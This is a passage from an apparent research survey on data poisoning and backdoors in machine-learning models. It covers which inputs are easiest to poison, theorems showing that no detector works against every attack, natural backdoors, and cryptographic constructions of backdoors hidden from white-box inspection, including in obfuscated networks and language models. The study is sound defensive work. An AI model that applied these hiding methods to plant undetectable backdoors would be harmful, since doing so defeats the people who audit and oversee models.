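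On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, EPA failed to identify which images were easy to poison. In one comparison, the attack succeeded in 25.0% of runs on low-EPA images and 65.6% on high-EPA ones. This is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts, so a defender who relied on EPA would have protected the wrong images. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to underfitting, because the model had only 500 training images per class and never learned the task well enough to make stable predictions during training. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding data.

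An earlier benchmark, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), found that attack results depend heavily on the experimental setting. It reproduced published attacks and changed one condition at a time. Two triggerless attacks started with success rates of 92% and 88%. The rates fell to 51% and 19% when the developer trained with random flips and crops of the images, which is routine practice. Both fell below 20% when the attacker did not know the victim's architecture. Flipping the target photograph left to right reduced the first attack's success to 7%, so even when one photograph of an object is easy to poison, other images of the same object may not be.

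Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that some studies had tested only one pair of classes, such as planes and frogs, and that success changed dramatically with randomly chosen pairs. They therefore recommended random targets, so that researchers cannot pick favourable ones. On their standard CIFAR-10 test, with 1% of the data poisoned and the network trained from scratch, the best attack succeeded 26% of the time and the others less than 3%. That best attack averaged 78.94% in Xu and colleagues' experiment on planes. The difference may arise because Schwarzschild and colleagues used random targets, trained for longer and averaged over three architectures, of which the attacker had access to only one, whereas Xu and colleagues let the attacker know the architecture and the training procedure.

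The two recommendations are compatible. Choosing targets at random allows a fair comparison between attacks, and the distribution of results across those targets shows which inputs are at risk. But a vulnerability score is valid only for a particular model, training procedure and budget, so a defender who changes any of these should compute it again.

### Why some inputs are easier

The reason is easier to see in a linear classifier, which divides its inputs with a flat boundary. An input close to the boundary changes sides if the boundary moves a little. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines an input's robustness as the fewest training labels that must change for some linear classifier to fit all the labels and give that input the answer the attacker wants. For one handwritten "0", changing two labels was enough to allow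 the answer "4".

Computing this number exactly is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Gupta and colleagues instead compute upper and lower bounds. On a census dataset with about 80,000 training examples, the upper bound was around 3% of the labels for nearly 60% of the test points. The lower bound was above 500 labels for 5% of the points but zero, and so uninformative, for 85%. Neither bound directly predicts whether an attack will succeed, because training may not choose the one classifier that makes the attacker's error, and a classifier that does not fit every label may make that error with fewer changes. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels their method had identified on the digits and retrained, the model gave the intended wrong answer only 17% of the time.

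Groups of inputs also differ in how easy they are to poison. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much poison it took to make a linear classifier misclassify at least half of a group. The best predictor was the difference in how well two models fit the clean data: the clean model and one that misclassifies the group. If the two fit almost equally well, training on the clean data only slightly favors the clean model, and a little poison can be enough to produce the other one. Poisoning distance similarly measures how far a clean model is from one that makes the attacker's error.

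Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that an input is easier to poison when more data is needed to classify it. Suppose the most efficient possible learner needs n clean examples to classify an input reliably, and the training set contains N examples. Under the conjecture, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples for that input, up to a constant factor. With 50,000 training examples, the limit would be on the order of 500 poisoned examples for an input that needs 100 clean ones, and ten for an input that needs 5,000. The intuition is that if N/n of the training examples are poisoned, a random sample of n will contain one of them on average.

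Wang and colleagues proved this for several simplified tasks but not in general. Their proof assumes an attacker who knows the data distribution and can both add and remove examples, which is more power than Xu and colleagues gave their attacker. Still, the result predicts the pattern Xu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, if the images that a model learns late or unreliably also take more data to learn.

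### Guarding the most vulnerable inputs

Xu and colleagues suggest manually checking the inputs that rank as most vulnerable, or comparing several models on them. This can work when the important inputs are known in advance. For example, the operator of a face-recognition system might have photographs of the few hundred people whose misidentification would do the most harm, and could have a person review any decision about those who rank as most vulnerable.

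Vulnerability alone is a poor guide to which inputs an attacker will target, because attackers also care about what they gain from an error. Even the inputs ranked least vulnerable are at risk, since nearly half of the attacks on high-EPA planes succeeded. If those photographs matter, they need protection too, and the ranking mainly helps decide which inputs to protect first.

All four measures also assume that the defender has clean data or a clean model, but the defender may not be sure of having either. If the training data already contain the poison, DPS could wrongly suggest that a target is safe, because a target that the poisoned models consistently mislabel would get a high score. EPA would be less prone to this error because it compares the predictions with the true label.

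Some defences offer a guarantee for each input instead of a ranking. Wang and colleagues analyse one that splits the training data among many models and lets them vote. Adding or removing one training example affects only one model, so the result is safe against a number of changes up to about half the winner's lead. If 151 of 250 models vote "plane" and 60 vote "bird", no attacker can change the result with 45 or fewer additions and removals. If the vote is 110 to 101, the guarantee covers only four. The guarantee is therefore weakest for inputs on which the models disagree. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) derives exact guarantees for infinitely wide networks, but only against changed labels.

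Defenders can also look for signs that an attack has already happened. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) take a list of inputs that the defender cares about and estimate how strongly each training example influenced the model's answer on each input. They identify a target by its unusually large number of very influential training examples. The method needs the training data but no clean model. Against one triggerless attack on CIFAR-10, it ranked the true target first about three times out of four. After finding the target, they repeatedly removed its most influential examples and retrained until the model stopped giving the attacker's label. This also removed about 0.02% of the clean data.

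They acknowledge that the method may miss an attack on an easy target, because an attacker who needs very few poisoned examples leaves few influential ones to find. The method may therefore be least reliable for the inputs that most need protection, which is a reason to protect them in advance as well.

Ranking individual inputs does not help against backdoors. Xu and colleagues exclude backdoor attacks because their difficulty depends heavily on the trigger, and an attacker can add the trigger to an input that scores as safe without it. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method covers backdoors, but only if the defender's list includes an input that already contains the trigger. In their test on recordings of spoken digits, tracing the poison from one such input and removing it cut the backdoor's overall success rate from 100% to 4.7%.

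## Why every detector must assume something about the attack

Hammoudeh and Lowd's method can miss attacks that need very little poison, and other detectors also miss some attacks. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that, in general, no detector can work whatever the attacker does. A year earlier, Khaddaj and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by asking how a trigger differs from any other pattern in the data.

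### Detection as a statistical test

A detector has to choose between two explanations: the developer trained on clean data, or the developer trained on partly poisoned data. It can wrongly flag a clean case (a false positive) or miss a poisoned one (a false negative). Pichler and colleagues average the two error rates and call the result the detector's risk:

risk = ½ × (false positive rate) + ½ × (false negative rate)

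A detector's risk is its chance of giving a wrong answer if half of all cases are poisoned. Guessing by coin toss has a risk of 1/2, and so does always answering "clean", which never raises a false alarm but misses every attack. If poisoning is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its risk is low.

In the set-up that Pichler and colleagues use, each clean training example is an independent draw from a distribution P_0, which gives the probability of every possible example (a picture together with its label). Poisoned examples come from another distribution, P_b. If the attacker controls a share γ of the data, the training examples come from a mixture of the two:

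P_1 = (1 − γ)·P_0 + γ·P_b

They then consider four detectors, each of which knows at least as much as the one before.

| What the detector has | Who might be in this position |
|---|---|
| The trained weights and some extra clean examples | Someone who has downloaded a model |
| The training data and some extra clean examples | A developer checking a dataset |
| The training data and the exact clean distribution P_0 | Nobody, for data as complex as photographs |
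| The training data, P_0 and the backdoor distribution P_b | A defender who also knows the attack |

Someone with the training data can train the model, and someone who knows P_0 can draw as many clean examples as they like. Any limit on one detector therefore also applies to those above it in the table.

### When clean and poisoned data are nearly the same

Even a detector that knows both distributions will fail if they are too similar. Total variation distance (TV) measures how different they are. For any yes-or-no question about an example, such as whether the picture contains a red square, the probability of a yes may differ between the two distributions. TV is the largest such difference over all possible questions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the answer to some question always reveals which distribution an example came from.

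For a detector that knows both distributions, with N training examples, Pichler and colleagues prove that

risk ≥ 1/2 − (γN/2) · TV(P_0, P_b)

The product γN is the expected number of poisoned examples. If that number is 50 and the distance is 0.01, the risk is at least 1/2 − 25 × 0.01 = 0.25. Even a defender who knows exactly how the attacker generates the poison is then wrong at least a quarter of the time. At a distance of 0.02, the bound reaches zero and no longer limits the detector.

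This bound matters less in practice than it seems to. At a distance of 0.01, the attacker could produce the same poison by drawing clean examples and changing only one in 100 of them. About 60% of the time, all 50 poisoned examples would be unchanged clean ones (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). Such an attack is hard to detect because it changes so little, and it would be unlikely to plant a backdoor. Pichler and colleagues therefore also consider attacks whose poison is very different from clean data, with a distance of at least 1 − β for some small β.

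### A detector that does not know the attack

Their main theorem concerns the detector that has the training data and knows the exact clean distribution but not P_b. If there are infinitely many possible examples, the detector's worst-case risk is 1/2, no better than a coin toss. This holds for any fixed training set size and any β above zero, and extra clean examples do not help.

The proof supposes that all possible examples are equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks one in 1,000 of them at random and draws all the poison from this hidden subset, so the distance between the clean and poison distributions is 0.999. A defender who knew the subset could detect the attack easily, because about 50 of 50,000 clean examples would belong to it by chance, and replacing 50 examples with poison would raise that number to about 100. Without knowing the subset, the defender sees 50,000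 examples that each look like an ordinary clean draw. The only clue is repetition, because draws from a small subset may include the same example twice. As the number of possible examples grows, the hidden subset grows too, and repeats become rarer until they no longer provide any evidence.

For every detector, then, some attack reduces it to guessing. It does not follow that one attack defeats every detector.

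When the number of possible examples |X| is finite, a detector can guarantee a risk of at most α only if the training set is large enough:

N ≥ ½·log 2α + √( ¼·(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1)·log(1/2α) )

The smallest dataset that Pichler and colleagues consider is Iris, a collection of 150 flower measurements with about 2.2 million possible examples. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, using natural logarithms, the bound is

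N ≥ −0.80 + √(0.65 + 2,238 × 1.609) ≈ 59.2

Iris is large enough to meet this condition, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that a suitable detector exists. A companion theorem does guarantee one if there is enough data, using a detector that compares how often each possible example occurs with how often it should. If 10% of the data were poisoned, the theorem's formula would require about four quadrillion examples. For Iris training sets of between 60 and four quadrillion examples, neither theorem settles whether a suitable detector exists. Adult and CIFAR-10, which are larger datasets, do not meet the first condition. Adult, a census dataset with fewer than 50,000 records, would need over three billion, and for CIFAR-10 the required number has about 3,700 digits.

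The CIFAR-10 figure counts every combination of pixels, most of which look like static, but the argument also works with a much smaller number. With 50,000 training examples, the formula rules out a guaranteed risk of 10% once there are about 1.6 trillion equally likely examples, and there are surely more distinct small photographs than that. Real photographs are not equally likely, so this is only a rough extension of the theorem.

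The proof doesn't require the attack to work, which is a more important limitation. The members of a random subset have nothing in common, so a network would probably learn no rule from them. The theorem therefore covers harmless poison too, which a defender doesn't need to detect. Pichler and colleagues give a toy example in which the attack works. The detector examines two-dimensional data along only one direction, and the attacker, who knows the direction, moves the classifier's boundary without changing what the detector measures. However, this attacker poisoned half of the 150 training examples, and the poison would have been detectable along another direction.

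The theorem also allows for detectors that work against particular attacks, as Pichler and colleagues acknowledge. If a defender can narrow down the possible distributions enough to learn what unfamiliar data look like, then with enough clean examples the detector can perform as close as desired to one built with knowledge of the attack. Reliable detection therefore depends on making a good assumption about the attack.

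### A trigger is one more feature of the data

Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers. Statisticians have good methods for removing outliers when the clean data follow a known form, such as a bell curve. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has such a description of photographs. Without one, they argue, a trigger is just another feature, a property that an example either has or lacks. "Contains a red square" is a feature in the same sense as "contains cat ears".

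In one demonstration on ImageNet, researchers added computer-generated hats to some of the training pictures of cats but left every label correct. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to call it a cat. It is not clear that a detector should flag those training pictures, because a collection of real photographs might also contain cats in hats.

In the other example, nobody tampered with the data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball" because of what the training pictures of that class look like. Adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes a model more likely to classify them as deer. Researchers call such a pattern a natural backdoor. It works like a trigger, but the model learned it from clean data.

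Like the theorem's hidden subset, the cats in hats are individually unremarkable, and only someone who thought to count hats would notice that there were too many. Unlike that subset, which is random, they share a pattern that a network can learn. The experiment therefore makes the theorem's worst case look less artificial, although it is an illustration and not a proof. Khaddaj and colleagues describe the edited pictures as only "somewhat" realistic, so a careful person might have spotted them.

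### What existing defences assume

If a trigger is only a feature, a defence needs a further assumption to distinguish it from other features. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four such assumptions, often unstated, in earlier work.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal representations | An attacker who expects this check can choose poison that blends in |
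| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch | A large, ordinary-looking object such as a hat can be the trigger |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones | Clean-label poison may be compatible with the ordinary task |
| The patterns needed for good accuracy each occur in more examples than the attacker controls | Many useful patterns are rare |

The last assumption underlies voting defences such as the one Wang and colleagues analysed. It conflicts with Feldman's argument that accurate models have to learn from rare examples. To remain accurate, these defences can therefore guarantee safety against only a small number of poisoned examples.

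Khaddaj and colleagues propose a fifth assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To define strength, they let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature when k training examples have that feature. A higher output means that the model favors the example's training label more clearly. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

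One more picture of a rare dog breed may considerably improve the model's answers on that breed, while one more picture containing grass changes little. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of training examples.

The justification for this assumption is that a successful attack must produce a strong feature. The model rarely gives triggered inputs the attacker's label when trained without poison and usually does when trained with all of it, so the output must rise steeply at some value of k. If another feature were stronger still, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one. This reasoning ties the assumption to the attack's success, unlike the other four assumptions. But the steep rise may occur at a value of k that the defender does not examine, and it does not guarantee that every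 natural feature is weaker.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption on eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, which poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the training data. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data and estimated how much each training example affected predictions on the others. They then ranked the examples by the trigger's estimated strength and measured how often a poisoned example ranked above a clean one. Chance would be 50%, and in seven of the eight cases the figure was between 97.0% and 99.9%.

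In the eighth it was only 60.9%. The budget was 5%, so a random half of the data still contained about 1,250 poisoned images. The models had already learned the trigger from those, so one more made no difference and the measured strength was near zero. Using 30% of the data raised the figure to 99.3%. The researchers could find and correct the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender would have to choose the subset size without that knowledge.

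The researchers computed these figures from the true list of poisoned images, to test the assumption. Finding the images without the list is harder, and an exact search was too slow even with commercial software. An approximate search ranked poisoned images above clean ones between 74.4% and 95.5% of the time. The researchers then removed the highest-ranked 10% of the data (20% for the attack that had caused trouble) and retrained. The retrained models classified between 83.1% and 85.1% of triggered images correctly, compared with between 10.7% and 75.6% before the removal, but their clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

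An earlier defence, which assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't help a model classify clean ones, did slightly better against six of the eight attacks. It did worse against the other two, both clean-label, and in its worst case the model classified only 71.3% of triggered images correctly. The strongest-feature method was more consistent, which is some evidence for its assumption, though all eight tests used the same dataset and network architecture.

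The method also removes a fixed share of the data whether or not any of it is poisoned. At a poisoning budget of 1.5%, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 images it removes are clean. It ranks examples by suspicion but does not determine whether an attack took place, which is the question Pichler and colleagues pose. They observe that almost all published defences have a similar gap, because researchers test them only on backdoored models and do not report how often the defences flag clean ones.

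### Intent, origin and natural backdoors

Planted features differ from natural ones in their origin, since an attacker added the red square and nobody added the antlers. But a detector may not be able to determine that origin from the data alone. Suppose a photographer who likes cats in hats and an attacker produce identical datasets. A detector that receives only the data must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. To tell them apart, a defender needs outside information, such as records of who contributed which pictures or a copy of the data from before the attacker had access.

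Whether a backdoor is planted or natural still affects what a defender should do next. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) argues that people should not use a model with a planted backdoor, but that natural backdoors are inevitable and users can learn to work around them. Removing every feature that could serve as a trigger would also remove useful ones, such as a deer's antlers.

Natural backdoors are a practical problem for trigger inversion, which searches a trained model for an input pattern that acts as a trigger. Liu and colleagues describe a small patch, resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, that made an ordinary ImageNet model misclassify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. They also examined 552 clean models from TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, and found that up to 40% had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted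 ones. When they let one search program look for large triggers, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 models.

Their remedy also assumes something about the attack. They treat a trigger as natural if it relies on the same internal features the model uses to tell the two classes apart, and as planted if it relies on different ones. This eliminated 78–100% of one detector's false positives, but false negatives rose by up to 30%. A planted trigger that resembled the target class could pass as natural.

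*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the TrojAI programme, confirms that false positives were a major issue throughout. The programme built 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, and recorded which were which, so it could score detectors on a difference that might not be detectable from the models alone. In nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the competing teams misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean test models, and the figures were lower in the other three.

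Reese and colleagues avoid the term "natural trojan" for weaknesses in clean image models because "trojan" implies intent. Their example is a satellite image classifier that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. It might mistake a military base with a soccer field for a school, and an adversary who discovered this could deliberately build a soccer field at a base. Because the weakness would have arisen naturally, even full knowledge of the training data's origin would not rule out such an attack.

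They also report evidence that the two kinds of weakness can often be distinguished. When they searched clean traffic-sign models for small patches that worked like triggers, the patches they found were less reliable than the planted triggers, which worked almost every time. A trigger's reliability can therefore help to separate planted backdoors from natural ones, as Khaddaj and colleagues assume. But TrojAI's organisers designed their triggers to be reliable, and an attacker who accepted a lower success rate could make the gap smaller.

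Models that analyse computer code show a similar pattern. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that natural backdoors were widespread across 44 combinations of model, task and target label. One cause was bias in the training data. For example, a variable name might occur mostly in code with a particular label. The natural triggers were less effective than planted ones, but inputs containing them were harder to separate from clean inputs in the model's internal representations. A detector that relies on this separation may therefore find planted backdoors and miss natural ones, while one that looks for any working trigger will find both but be unable to tell them apart.

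### Must an attack that works leave a trace?

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) reply most directly to these negative results in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They object that an attacker can break assumptions about how poison affects a model, and that the guaranteed version of Khaddaj and colleagues' method takes far too long to run. They argue that an effective attack must disturb the statistical relationship between poisoned and clean data, and that a test can detect this even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

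Esfandiari and colleagues' test uses conformal prediction, which judges whether a new example looks typical of a dataset. If the dataset and the example are both clean, the example passes at a 95% confidence level at least 95% of the time. When the example is checked against two independent clean datasets, it should pass both checks at least 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90% of the time. If it passes both much less often, something is wrong with at least one dataset. On a traffic-sign dataset, they report a false negative rate 1.2% higher than the best existing method's and a false positive rate 0.4% lower.

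This does not contradict Pichler and colleagues, because the two results cover different attacks. The theorem's worst case includes poison that does nothing, while Esfandiari and colleagues consider only attacks that succeed, and they guarantee only that detection is better than guessing. They also assume that the order of the clean examples does not matter and that the defender has reference data from when the source was clean. A developer who collects everything from the web at once may have no such data. Their definition of success excludes attacks that add new examples instead of altering existing ones. A dataset can also drift away from its reference for innocent reasons, so a failed test would not prove tampering.

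Research on control systems has found a similar limit. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) considers an adversary who can change unprotected measurements in any way, and proves that a detector that accepts every attack-free dataset must also accept at least one poisoned dataset. It too suggests using a stretch of data known to be clean as extra information.

Defenders can do much more once they have examples of the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker plants a rule only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with white-box access can reconstruct it from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. But the defender must already know which inputs set off the backdoor, and Kaneko treats detecting that a backdoor exists as a separate problem. Pichler and colleagues prove limits that come from missing information,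 so more computing power would not remove them. Even when the information is there, finding it may take more computation than any defender can carry out.

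## Whether a backdoor can be hidden from every efficient test

Cryptography relies on problems that are solvable in principle but not in practice. For example, the product of two very large prime numbers determines the primes, but no known method can find them on an ordinary computer in a realistic time. A backdoor might be protected in the same way, so that a defender with every weight of a model still could not tell whether the model is safe.

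### Differences that no feasible test can find

Computational indistinguishability makes this idea precise. Suppose that an honest developer's procedure produces models from one distribution and an attacker's procedure produces them from another. A test A examines a model and either flags it or does not. Its advantage is

advantage = | Pr[A flags an attacker's model] − Pr[A flags an honest model] |

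The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where n sets the size of the problem, such as the length of a secret key. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every fixed c > 0. A test with advantage a has a risk (the average of its two error rates) of at least ½ − a/2, so a test with a negligible advantage is little better than random guessing.

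A slow test may still detect the backdoor. A defender could try every possible secret key, but with a 128-bit key and a trillion attempts a second, this would take about ten billion billion years.

Theorems of this kind are conditional. They show that anyone who could detect the backdoor efficiently could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard, but nobody has proved that these problems are hard. They also describe what happens as n grows, so they do not establish how well a backdoor would be hidden in a model of a given size.

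### Four different tasks

"Undetectable" can suggest that a defender is helpless, but detection is only one of four things a defender might want to do.

| Task | What the defender has after succeeding |
|---|---|
| Detecting a backdoor | A correct answer to whether the model has one |
| Finding a trigger | One input that sets off the backdoor |
| Reconstructing the trigger rule | A way to predict whether any given input will set it off |
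| Removing the behaviour | A model, or a single answer, that the attacker no longer controls |

A defender might be able to recognise a trigger without being able to find one. Similarly, anyone can check whether a digital signature is genuine, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one.

### What an attacker who controls training can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, and could sell this service to applicants. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

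The first result concerns black-box access and assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, every training procedure has a corresponding backdoor that no efficient black-box test can detect. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so red-teaming would find only the faults that the original already had. This is true even if the defender has the weights, although they might then notice that something had been added to the model. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing some inputs that trigger it does not help anyone make another.

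The second theorem covers white-box access, but only for random-feature models, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from an honest one, even given all the weights and the training data. A similar theorem covers another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. These backdoors are replicable, meaning that someone who sees one input and its altered version can alter any other input in the same way to trigger the backdoor.

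Neither theorem is about data poisoning. In the first, the attacker modifies the finished model directly and doesn't need the training data. In the second, the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Someone who can only add examples to a dataset has less control than either attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that existing defences would probably expose a backdoor planted by poisoning.

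The second theorem means that a proof that the supplier ran the right algorithm on the right data is not enough, because the supplier may have rigged the random numbers. The client could supply these numbers instead, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as one server is honest. Producing such proofs takes the supplier considerably more work than training alone. They suit a supplier who provides only computing power, because a client who also depends on the supplier's expertise has no agreed algorithm to check against.

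Further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rewritten so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. They leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive further training.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the white-box theorem proves the backdoor is hidden, but not that the key gives its holder any advantage. For the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the attacker's own. The bank's model would still be unsafe, but the company would have no special power over it.

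### Extensions to deeper networks

The white-box theorem left open whether an attacker could hide a backdoor in more general models. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) give a partial answer in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They assume that honest developers obfuscate their networks before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets, by rewriting them to behave as before but be very hard to understand. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with identical behaviour. If this form of obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, then for any training method followed by obfuscation, an attacker can plant a backdoor that is both undetectable with white-box access and non-replicable.

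The assumption about honest developers matters because, if they release ordinary weights, an obfuscated network stands out immediately. Bogdanov and colleagues add that known obfuscation methods of this kind are far too inefficient to use in practice.

The paper's own theorem needs no obfuscation and covers deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m, the remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored distributions is then about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this would be 0.1, so any test would have a risk of at least 45%. This guarantee is weaker than a negligible advantage, but it holds against a defender with unlimited computing power.

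For any input, this backdoor lets the attacker find a different input to which the network gives almost the same output, but it does not let them choose the label. Someone could use it to get a harmful file past a filter, for example. Networks of this type without the backdoor also contain such pairs, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody without the key can find them efficiently. The attacker's advantage is almost entirely in knowing where the pairs are, so there is very little in the weights to detect.

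| Result | Models covered | Defender's access | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | Any classifier | Queries only | The finished model |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second theorem | Random-feature models | Weights and training data | Random numbers used in training |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks that honest developers would obfuscate | Weights | The finished model |
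| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | Weights, with unlimited computing power | Random numbers used for the first layer |

None of the white-box theorems in the table covers an ordinary deep network whose layers are all trained and whose developer releases the plain weights. Bogdanov and colleagues mention other work from 2026 on trained image classifiers, but that work relies on different assumptions and weaker notions of undetectability.

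### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Some backdoors are undetectable in the model itself, so in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender the easier task of judging one particular input when the model receives it. They describe this as a game about a class F of functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
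2. Chance selects the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function and run it on further random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

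The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it, because otherwise defence can be impossible even for very simple functions. One example is the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one special input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could choose an f whose special input is x* and an f* whose special input is another random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function with a random special input and an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so this rule is the main difference between the game and practice.

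Whether the defender can win depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane into two sides have a VC dimension of 3: they can separate three points in a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

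max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε) )

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can be almost certain of winning if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F), and may do no better than guess if it is much larger.

The defence behind this result checks the suspect function's answer to an input against predictions learned from a sample of its answers. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the function, keeping the sample small enough that it probably includes no answers the backdoor has changed. They then predict the answer to the input from the sample alone, repeat this with fresh samples and take a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's answer, they reject the input. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, each sample would have about 200,000 inputs and, according to the proof, the chance of error would be about 1.5%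 with enough votes.

This defender does better when a backdoor changes fewer answers, even though such backdoors are harder to find by testing accuracy on random inputs. But the VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights. If the VC dimension were a billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change far fewer than one answer in a billion. Above that rate, the attacker can use inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way, so changing one answer produces another plausible member of F. This is the spare capacity that Manoj and Blum described.

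The general method also takes exponential time. A faster version exists for any class that is efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can find an accurate approximation to any function in the class from random labelled examples. Defence is sometimes much easier than learning. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an endpoint with an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that changes very few answers must involve an endpoint that takes many tests to reach, and ordinary inputs rarely reach such endpoints. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million needs 30 or more tests. The defender can therefore reject inputs that need unusually many tests, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

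If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, is not efficiently defendable. An attacker could change a circuit's answer on the trigger alone, and no efficient defender would do noticeably better than guessing. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence would work for every possible network. Defences could still work on the networks that training actually produces, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction.

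They hope to find more defences that, like the one for decision trees, examine how a function reaches its answer. But looking for unusual internal activity will not always be enough. In one of their examples, a logical formula has a backdoor on a single input, yet every gate receives every combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so no individual gate does anything unusual on the trigger. Rewriting the formula can still expose the backdoor.

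### Why planting a rule through labels makes it learnable

All these hidden backdoors require an attacker who controls more than the training data. Kaneko proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot hide a backdoor rule this way. The proof covers the dirty-label backdoors that dominate research on language models.

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if the input x should set off the backdoor and V(x) = 0 otherwise. The attacker supplies a set S of inputs, each labelled according to V. Training on S produces a model, and B(model, x) is 1 if the model gives the attacker's output on x. Kaneko then treats the whole process as a single function:

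h_S(x) = B( Train(S), x )

This function starts from labelled examples of V and predicts V on new inputs, which is exactly what a learning algorithm does. If the backdoor fails to fire on a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and fires by mistake on a share ε₀ of the others, the error of h_S is

Pr[h_S(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0]

Kaneko counts both missed triggers and false activations as errors, because a backdoor that fires on every input has a perfect attack success rate without having learned the rule. If half the inputs are triggers, a backdoor that misses 10% of them and fires on 2% of the rest predicts V with an error of 6%.

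A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and obtain an equally good predictor. The defender can learn the rule if any efficient algorithm can, and if none can, the attacker's training will also fail, because successful training would be an efficient algorithm for learning the rule.

A secret key does not change this. If the model needs the key as part of its input, a white-box defender can read it there. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

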